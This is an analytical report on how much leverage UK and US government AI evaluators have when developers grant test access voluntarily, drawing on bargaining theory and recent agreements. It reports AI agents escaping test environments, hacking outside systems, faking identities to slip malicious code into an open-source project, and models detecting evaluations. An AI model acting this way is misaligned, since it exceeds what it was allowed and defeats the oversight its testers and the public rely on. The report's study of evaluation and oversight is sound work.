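# The bargaining power of government AI evaluators when access to frontier models is voluntary

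## The public bodies that test frontier models, and how they get access

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies (the developers) train them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, governments have set up public bodies to run their own tests of these models, mainly for abilities that could do serious harm if misused. Two of these government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute) and a center in the US Commerce Department that has had three names (the US center).

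Neither body can compel a developer to hand anything over. Developers grant access by voluntary agreement, and can refuse or withdraw it without breaking a law. Evaluators mainly want pre-deployment access, meaning access to a model before its release, because the developer can then still fix a fault, add a safeguard or hold the model back.

### What a tester looks for

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of experiments on an unreleased model. Testers might have the model try to break into a practice computer network. They might also ask it questions that would stump someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen, and judge how much the answers would help that person.

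A model's capabilities and safeguards need separate tests, usually on separate versions of the model. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. A refusal to discuss nerve agents doesn't show how much information about them the model could provide, so to measure its capabilities, testers need a copy with the refusals reduced or removed. They also need the version that the public will get, so that they can attack its safeguards.

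*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists what the British institute was founded to look for: dual-use capabilities (help with cybercrime, biology and chemistry, disinformation, and acquiring weapons); societal impacts such as biased outputs, privacy harms and manipulation; the strength of safeguards; and loss of control, which includes deceiving human operators, self-replicating, and adapting when people try to intervene. The US center, housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works from a shorter list. Its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes a focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The page does not name loss of control.

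Developers run tests like these themselves, but the British founding paper gave two reasons for a government to run them too. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, where nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require information that governments don't share with companies, such as the knowledge of weapons needed to judge whether a model would help someone build one.

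Ministers conceded that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's capabilities. They said the UK institute would not declare any system "safe", would not be a regulator, and would not be responsible for release decisions. A developer that gets an alarming result from the institute can therefore lawfully release the model immediately.

### Two bodies, five names

The British body came first. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, the same month it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on serious risks with security implications rather than on bias or freedom of speech. This reduced the societal work planned in the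 institute's founding paper.

The American body has been renamed twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a shift from AI safety to AI acceleration was expected, but the center kept testing models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably because of an executive order from the end of September. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives,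 formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), that order rebranded AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies.

The center's mission is now to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and to serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. It is also charged with representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These last two roles fit awkwardly with testing American developers' models.

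The center doesn't need a developer's permission to test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. It has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Permission matters for models that a developer keeps on its own servers, and for every model before its release.

It has become unclear who runs the center. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, reportedly lost the director's job after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported that by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that about six months earlier Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office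 of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the center. Three senior people from the center were now to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The reports rest on unnamed sources, but they all point toward more White House control. A developer that negotiates with the center may in practice be negotiating with the White House, which can offer and threaten much more.

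### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US institute in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements' main provision was that NIST would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The briefing adds that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover all frontier developers.

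On 5 May 2026, the center announced a second round of agreements, with Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and xAI. The official account is a short NIST press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, issued when the center was still called CAISI. The agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment after release and joint research. They allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. According to the press release, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which a proper capability test requires, but it does not specify which developers don't, or when.

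The center also reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This is limited evidence that voluntary access produces real tests, because the center did not publish a list of the evaluations. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many models were tested, how many evaluations took place early enough to affect a release, or whether any developer changed anything as a result.

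NIST said the older agreements had also been "renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memorandums of understanding (MOUs), which record what the parties intend to do but usually aren't legally enforceable. It is unclear from the announcement whether the new terms gave the center more or less than the old ones did.

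No public document specifies how many days before a release the center receives a model, whether a developer must offer every major model or may choose, what testers may see beyond the model's answers, or what happens if the developer and evaluator disagree. Suppose the center concludes that a model would give real help to someone attacking a power grid, but the developer thinks the test is unrealistic and plans to launch in a week. No public document gives the center a right to delay the launch or to warn anyone outside government, or requires the developer even to reply in writing. NIST describes what should follow from a test as "voluntary product improvements".

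### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of it concerns the defense of government computers and critical infrastructure, but Section 3 deals with access to models.

Under clause 3(a), officials must build a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold for the results. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials. Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model with alarming skill in biology but a mediocre record at hacking would not qualify.

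This text gives the US center no role. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) share the lead, and they consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. By June, the government therefore had two channels for examining unreleased models: the center's agreements, which cover several kinds of risk, and a new process under security agencies, which covers one.

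Clause 3(b), the voluntary part, calls for a framework through which developers "would be able to" cooperate with the government but would not have to. They could ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They could also work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

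The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government can get access on 1 September at the earliest. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that offers only three is still within the terms of the order.

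Under clause 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials may build on that section. A later section of the order preserves whatever authority agencies already hold under other laws, so developers may not always be able to refuse in practice. The Congressional Research Service points out that the same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress weigh the order against such episodes.

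The same briefing describes gaps that a voluntary design can leave. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and it relies on existing appropriations rather than new money. According to the Congressional Research Service, a developer that takes part would collaborate more closely on security with defense and civilian agencies, but would also face more probing questions about the model's architecture, its training data and the results of the developer's own attacks on it.

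### An unpublished framework and a published accord

Officials had 60 days to write the framework and finished roughly on time. On 3 August, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration had settled the details of the voluntary hacking tests. Days before, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported that one of its agents escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already visited to discuss them and his company's upcoming models. The public did not learn what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

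The White House has still not published its framework for testing AI models, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed in September. By then, large companies had read it but open-source developers largely had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and a coalition from left and right was calling for its release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and soon received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) included screenshots showing that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. The two sides then agreed in September on producing documents, but the administration later declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing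 Framework*.

Because the framework's text is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is voluntary in practice. Marcus describes it as a means of deciding which models developers can release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, uses the word "licensing", though the order says it does not create a licensing system. Outsiders can't check whether a developer that skips the tests would face consequences, and a developer that is unsure has reason to act as if it would. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose pre-deployment access to American models through a US decision in which British officials had no part.

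Trump and company executives signed an industry accord on 29 September 2026, and Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social media site, the same day. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the companies behind it as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord has four voluntary steps. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

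None of the steps in these reports involves testing by a government evaluator. The auditor is a partner of the company and reports to its board. The accord's signatories also differ from the companies that have agreements with the center. Microsoft agreed to government testing in May but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the center's announced partners. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. The statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" may have the most bearing on later bargaining.

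The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under a binding law, the AI Act. The Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer that refuses.

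## How bargaining power works when access is voluntary

A developer that can refuse a test will accept one only if accepting leaves it better off. The evaluator can also turn down a poor offer and hope for a law. Environmental economists have adapted the economic theory of bargaining to a similar case, in which a company does something costly for a government because a law might otherwise make it do more.

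### Outside options and surplus

A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. The surplus is what the two sides together get from an agreement beyond their outside options, and without a surplus they have nothing to negotiate about.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out how two rational parties would divide a surplus, starting from three conditions. The parties never settle on a deal if another available deal would suit both of them better. If they would pick a certain deal from a long list, they would also pick it from any shorter list that includes it. And if their positions are identical, they gain equally. Nash proved that only one rule meets all three conditions: choose the agreement that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. As a formula, the parties maximise

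(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the parties get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their outside options.

Suppose two companies can earn $10m by working together and nothing apart. They split the money evenly because that makes the product of their shares largest: $5m each gives 25, while $7m and $3m gives 21. Now suppose the first company could earn $4m without the second. The surplus from working together is then $6m, and the first company gets its $4m plus half the surplus, or $7m, though it contributes no more than before. A party can therefore do better by improving its own outside option or by making the other side's worse.

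Nash assumed that the parties have equal bargaining skill and that each fully knows the other's preferences. Later economists relaxed the first assumption by giving each side's gain a weight, so that a stronger negotiator takes more of the surplus. The second assumption fits AI testing poorly because a developer knows how much a delay would hurt it, and the evaluator can't check. Nash also considered only cases where neither party can hurt the other without its consent. A government can hurt a developer without its consent, as one did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

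### Agreements made because a law may follow

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) applies bargaining theory to pollution. In its model, a regulator and a firm negotiate over how much the firm will cut its emissions. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a cut by law. The probability of that law, p, is the legislative threat, and neither side can change it.

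The firm accepts any cut that costs it no more than the law would cost on average, which is p times the cost of complying. The regulator accepts any cut that does at least as much good as the law would do on average. In an earlier version of the work, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) showed that with a single firm, some agreement always satisfies both. A higher p generally produces a bigger cut. If p is high enough, the parties may agree on the cut that would be best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

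*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) explains why some agreements are acceptable to both sides. Suppose a law would require a cut of 100 tonnes and has an even chance of passing. Both sides prefer a certain cut of 50 tonnes to that gamble, because the firm avoids the last 50 tonnes, which cost the most to remove, and the public is sure of the first 50, which do the most good. In the paper's version of the model, an agreement also saves the regulator the money and effort of getting a law through.

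Political scientists have a similar idea, the "shadow of hierarchy", which describes how the state's power to give orders affects people even before it gives any. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, used it to study self-regulation by European industries. They note that in technically complex fields, politicians increasingly rely on private actors, who know more, to shape policy. Legislators who need AI developers' help to write a sensible testing law may therefore find it harder to threaten them with one.

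### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that each day of pre-deployment testing costs a developer $5m by delaying launch by a day. Testing is also worth $20m to the developer, since the testers find flaws and cooperation earns goodwill. If the parties reach no agreement, a law may follow requiring 60 days of testing, at a total cost to the developer of $360m. Each side's bargaining power depends on how likely the parties think that law is.

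An agreement on t days leaves the developer with 20 − 5t million dollars, while refusing leaves it with −360p million on average, so it accepts at most (20 + 360p)/5 days. The evaluator in this example cares only about days of testing. It can expect 60p days without an agreement, so it accepts no fewer than that.

| Legislative threat (p) | Evaluator's minimum (days) | Developer's maximum (days) | Even split (days) |
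|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 40 | 35 |

The even split is also the Nash solution, because each side's gain changes by a fixed amount with every extra day.

Even with no threat of a law, the developer allows a few days of testing because testing is useful to it. At p = 0.5, it agrees to 35 days, at a net cost of $155m, because it would otherwise face an expected loss of $180m. The range of possible agreements also widens as the threat grows. Each day of testing costs the developer $6m under the law and $5m under an agreement, so the more likely the law is, the more the two sides gain by avoiding it.

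Negotiating skill matters much less than the threat. At p = 0.1, the toughest negotiator gets at most 11.2 days, while at p = 0.5 the weakest gets 30.

Bluffing helps the developer a little, because the evaluator doesn't know its real costs. At p = 0.1, if the developer convinces the evaluator that a day's delay costs $10m instead of $5m, the developer's maximum appears to be 8.6 days instead of 11.2, and an even split gives 7.3 days instead of 8.6. The gain is small because the bluff also raises the law's apparent cost to $660m, since 60 days of waiting would seem to cost another $300m.

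Now suppose the evaluator has only enough staff to test for 10 days, and a law would not add more. At p = 0.5 the developer would concede up to 40 days, but the evaluator can use only 10. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then gains the evaluator 8 days of testing instead of 33. The developer keeps most of the benefit because it avoids an expected loss of $180m by accepting a net cost of $30m. If p were zero, an evaluator with enough staff to test for 60 days would still get only 2. An evaluator therefore needs both authority and budget to make full use of either.

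If the law also funded 60 days of testing, an evaluator with staff for only 10 days could expect 30 days by waiting for the legislature at p = 0.5, so it would do better to refuse any voluntary agreement. A small budget can therefore prevent an agreement altogether, as well as limit how much testing an agreement provides.

### Developers in a race

The example has a single developer, but real developers have rivals, and much of the harm from a delay comes from falling behind them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. Leaving aside any change in the risk of catastrophe, a lab that slows down alone loses 2.75% of its expected payoff for a month's delay. If all three labs slow down together,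 their odds of winning don't change, and each loses 0.25%.

The ratio of 11 to 1 rests on an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the model would reproduce an assumed speed of research, and the model covers years of development rather than the few weeks before a launch. But it seems right that waiting costs a developer less when its rivals must wait too, and this makes the simple bargain harder to reach. In the worked example, most of the law's $360m cost comes from waiting 60 days at $5m a day. If the law made every rival wait too, Gan's ratio would cut the cost of waiting from $300m to about $27m, and the total cost of the law to about $87m. At p = 0.5, the developer would then accept at most 12.7 days of testing that its rivals did not face, while the evaluator would still insist on at least 30. They would not agree, and the developer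 might reasonably prefer the law.

This gives an evaluator a reason to seek the same terms from all the leading developers at once, since each loses less from a delay that its rivals share. A voluntary agreement of this kind is hard to sustain. In Gan's model, each developer would gain by speeding up again if the others kept to a common pace. Gan also points out that the White House accord of September 2026 contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

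Another weakness of a threat aimed at the whole industry is free-riding. If one developer's cooperation persuades Congress that no law is needed, developers that gave no access benefit too. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reached a somewhat more hopeful result. In their model, the government threatens a whole industry with an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target, and a subgroup of firms still has an interest in taking part even though the others free-ride.

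When one negotiation covers several firms, the least willing firm may set the terms. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, calls this the "toughest firm principle". The US center signs a separate agreement with each developer, so a reluctant one can't directly weaken the others' commitments. Dawson and Segerson's model is closer to this arrangement, and it suggests some companies will sign and others will stay out.

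### Dealings that repeat

A developer keeps releasing new models, and the evaluator will want to see the next one. These repeated dealings can sustain an agreement that no court enforces. A developer that gives the evaluator a weakened copy of one model can expect suspicion over the next, and perhaps a stronger push for legislation.

In *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, Cavaliere (1999) studied a monopolist whose customers care about the environmental quality of its products. If the parties deal only once, the firm may cut corners, and quality stays low. If they deal repeatedly, the firm may behave better to build a reputation, but that depends on what the other side can learn. An evaluator has no reason to lower its opinion of a developer if it never discovers that the developer withheld something, and the public can't punish a breach of terms it hasn't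 read.

Enforcement is weak in other voluntary schemes too. Most agreements with polluters are not legally binding, which is the starting point for Glachant's model in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (2004). In that model, an agreement never achieves the best outcome for society, though it does better than legislation passed under lobbying by polluters. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), when a commitment carries no penalty, companies can decline to take part, claim to take part without doing so, do some of what the government recommended, or do it in a way that nobody can verify.

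A voluntary agreement also weakens if the threat behind it fades. Suppose the parties settle on 35 days at p = 0.5, and a year later an election cuts p to 0.1. The developer can now withdraw, and a new negotiation would give the evaluator 8.6 days. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. The causes include growing company influence, which Barnett considers reversible, and society's dependence on AI, which would be harder to undo. Both would lower p. An evaluator that expects this should ask early for things it can keep, such as test methods and trained staff, rather than rely on promises of access to later models.

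The evaluator would also lose access to future models if the relationship ended, so it may judge the current one leniently.

### Threats that nobody believes

The outcome in the example depends on what each party believes about p. If the developer thinks p is 0.1, it will allow at most 11.2 days. If the evaluator thinks p is 0.3, it will hold out for 18 days. They won't agree, even though each is acting sensibly given its beliefs.

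The officials who negotiate rarely control the threat. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator proposes a law and has to win over the legislators, and a higher chance of success costs more effort. Companies can push the other way. If a firm and a regulator both spend money to influence the legislature, the chance of a law in their model depends on what each side has at stake:

p = regulator's stake / (regulator's stake + firm's stake)

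In the worked example, the law would cost the developer $360m. If the regulator valued the law at $40m, p would be 40/400, or 0.1. For p to reach 0.5, the regulator would have to value the law at $360m, as much as the developer would lose. Large companies that stand to lose a lot from a law can therefore make it less likely, which weakens the threat that gives them a reason to negotiate.

A firm can also weaken the threat of a law by behaving better before the talks begin. If it has already cut some pollution, a law would achieve less, so the regulator has less reason to fight for one. Fleckinger and Glachant found that a firm that makes such an early cut ends up agreeing to do less overall than it otherwise would have. A firm does this only if it faces a strong negotiator. The early cut does no harm if the regulator can affect only how strict the law is, and not whether it passes.

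The September accord could work the same way. If private audits persuade Congress that a testing law is less urgent, and p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the evaluator in the example loses 26.4 days of testing. The companies may have signed for other reasons, and the audits may still be worthwhile. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, self-regulation makes the public better off when no voluntary negotiation follows it.

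A developer will also concede no more than what it gains from the reduction in the threat that its cooperation brings. Suppose the chance of a law is 50% without an agreement and 40% with one. Cooperation then reduces the chance by only 10 percentage points, so the developer will concede at most 11.2 days, as if p were 0.1. The US center has this problem because it can't promise that Congress won't regulate a cooperative developer.

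A threat to legislate can fail even when people believe it. Meyer studied self-regulation in Europe's intermodal transport industry, which moves containers between ships, trains and trucks. The European Commission's threat to legislate seemed very credible, and public bodies had considerable control over the industry's own rule-making. Both conditions should have favored self-regulation, but the threat did not have the predicted effect. So a high p is probably not enough by itself.

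At the other extreme, a voluntary program may exist because the threat of legislation is close to zero. Segerson and Miceli treat an agreement as something a firm accepts to head off a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) suggests that governments may instead turn to voluntary programs when political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger, and reward participants with modest technical help and good publicity. Programs of this kind seem to achieve little. According to a review in the magazine *Resources* (2007), they appear to cut energy use or carbon emissions by about 5% at most. Bigger incentives brought in more participants but did little to increase what each one achieved. An evaluator that counts its signed agreements could likewise overestimate its access, since many developers could sign and each allow only two days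 of testing.

### A government that wants the developers to succeed

Unlike the evaluator in the worked example, a real government cares what testing costs the developer, because it wants the jobs, tax revenue and military advantages that the company may bring. If it counted every dollar the developer lost as its own loss, it would want the $360m law only if it valued 60 days of testing at more than $360m, or $6m a day. If it counted half the developer's losses, the threshold would be $3m a day. A developer that can see how much the government cares about its losses will lower its estimate of p.

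Developers encourage this way of counting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission in which OpenAI argued that state AI laws could harm American competitiveness and national security. The company proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In the worked example's terms, these companies were offering cooperation in exchange for a lower p. If the government accepts, it may get some testing now but gives up the means of asking for more later.

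Segerson and Miceli's more optimistic results depend on the assumption that the regulator wants what is best for society. Hansen modeled several kinds of political process and warned that voluntary agreements can leave society worse off. Giving the legislature an effective veto over these agreements reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

The current US administration clearly wants American AI developers to move fast. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the September accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government that is friendly to developers can still threaten them, and according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. But a law that only made the accord's steps compulsory would not require any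 government testing, so the evaluator would gain nothing by holding out for it.

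## What developers decide about a test

The worked example measured a test only in days, but two ten-day tests can reveal very different amounts. A developer also decides which version of a model to share, whether to turn off its safeguards and how much of the model's inner workings to show, and it can bargain over what the evaluator publishes. Since the agreements give few details, the best evidence comes from accounts of particular tests and from cases where access came late or not at all.

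### When a model counts as released

On 25 March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public and labelled it "experimental". At the Seoul AI summit a year earlier, the company had promised to assess its models' risks before deploying them and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in the assessment. TIME reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking this promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK institute was among the model's testers, but it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

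The parliamentarians wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Without a definition like that, a developer can call its first public version an experiment and hold the "pre-deployment" test later. A late test can still measure what a model can do, but by then anyone can exploit the flaws it finds.

Google seems to have changed its practice. A January 2026 question to ministers, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presupposes that Google DeepMind gave the institute Gemini 3 before release.

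### Which checkpoint, and for how long

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. The developer knows which checkpoints exist and which one it plans to release, but the evaluator sees only those the developer provides.

The developer's choice of which checkpoint to provide can change the result. In April 2026, the UK institute published a test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later, the institute tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on that simulation and three of ten on a second one that no model had completed before, according to results quoted by Shah (2026)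 in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts is a small sample, so luck may explain some of the improvement. Still, with only the earlier checkpoint, the institute would have had no evidence that the model could complete the second simulation.

An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the model may change before launch. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results but leaves less time to act on them. A developer could share both, though this would mean more work for its staff.

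Neither the UK institute nor the developers appear to have published how long the institute's tests last. The only official figure is the American order's maximum of 30 days. A short test can include automated tasks, but it may leave no time for studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task, because testers must recruit participants and watch them work.

Short tests also leave little time to check repairs. In 2025, the UK institute repeatedly attacked the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can act on a user's behalf online. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to change its products, policy enforcement and filter training. After changes like these, testers need another round to find out whether the old attacks still work. Some repairs are quick. OpenAI fixed two flaws that the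 US center found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The flaws could let an attacker remotely control a user's session and impersonate the user, and the center's demonstration attack worked about half the time.

### Safeguards on and off

For the GPT-5 work, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute "helpful-only" versions, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. It also let testers read the reasoning of its safety monitor, a separate AI system that watches for dangerous exchanges. Anthropic has given unusual access too. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both companies with providing "non-public tooling and safeguard details".

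These details matter because a model usually has several layers of protection. Suppose a tester disguises a request for help with a pathogen and gets no answer. Unless the tester can see how the safeguards responded, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. If the model produced an answer and the filter blocked it, the next attack should target the filter. Real attackers don't have this information, so a well-informed tester's success may overstate how easily an outsider could break in. But outsiders can keep trying for months after a launch, and a well-informed tester may find the same flaw in days.

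The published accounts of this work are encouraging, but they describe collaborations that both sides were happy to publicise. Nobody repeated the tests with less access, so it is unclear how many of the vulnerabilities testers with ordinary access would have missed.

A July 2026 test shows what evaluators can find when safeguards are off. The UK institute gave agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the open internet and turned off the companies' filters against hacking. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried and failed to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to persuade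 one of them to accept the code.

The institute might never have seen this behaviour with the filters on, but because they were off, the result is a poor guide to what ordinary customers will experience. Developers also have a fair reason to be cautious about turning off a model's safeguards for a test, because they then depend on the evaluator to contain the model. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that its security team noticed the problem through unusual data transfers leaving the institute's own research systems.

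### Three levels of access

A 2026 report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, distinguishes three levels of access (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

| Level | What the tester gets | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The model's answers and basic documentation | Raw reasoning, internal activity, any means of changing the model |
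| Grey box | Raw reasoning, the probabilities behind each word, some internal activity, the ability to train the model further, fuller documentation | The full weights and training data |
| White box | The weights, all internal activity, training data, design documents and internal test results | Little about the model itself |

The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model.

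A black-box tester can learn a great deal by questioning a model, but can ask only a limited number of questions and chooses them based on guesses about what might go wrong. Hurel and colleagues also cite Stephen Casper and others, who argue that testers may misidentify the cause of an answer if they can't see how the model works.

Models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy. Evaluators who see only a model's answers can't tell whether it is safe or behaves well only when tested. Raw reasoning, the text that many models produce while working toward an answer, may reveal the difference, though a model can also recognise a test without writing that down.

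Being able to train a model further helps testers find out whether it scored poorly because it lacks a skill or because it didn't use it. If a few hours of extra training raise its score on a hacking test from 10% to 60%, the model probably had the skill already. Being able to search the training data helps testers avoid overrating a model, since one that saw the test questions during training may score well from memory.

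### The security case for limits

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what testers see, since thieves could exploit the same access. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to various security risks. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, a medium rating that it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and a low rating that its contribution is limited or indirect. These are some of their ratings, with a dash where they consider the combination not applicable:

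| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading weights and internal activity | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or safeguards | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

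Even plain questions carry some risk of theft, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. But paying customers can ask questions too, so once a model is public, a few testers add little risk. The high rating for bypassing safeguards is also a weak reason to refuse access, because looking for ways around safeguards is part of a tester's job. The developer can reasonably worry about what happens to the findings, but the two sides can agree on how to handle them.

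The case for protecting weights is much stronger. A thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't get the copy back. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues propose ways to give deep access more safely. Testers could examine the weights inside a secure environment that prevents them from taking copies out. Developers could screen the testers, log their sessions and give them passwords that expire. These measures would address much of the concern about theft. However, Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls. A developer that hasn't built a secure environment can truthfully say that deep access would be dangerous, and the evaluator can't build one for it.

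The ratings are judgments based on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts, and the report calls them indicative. Google funded the project, which also included evaluators and independent researchers. The ratings cover private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators, so they may not fit the UK institute well. A government may have vetted staff and classified facilities, which would lower the risks. But an institute that holds unreleased models from several companies would be an unusually attractive target for spies.

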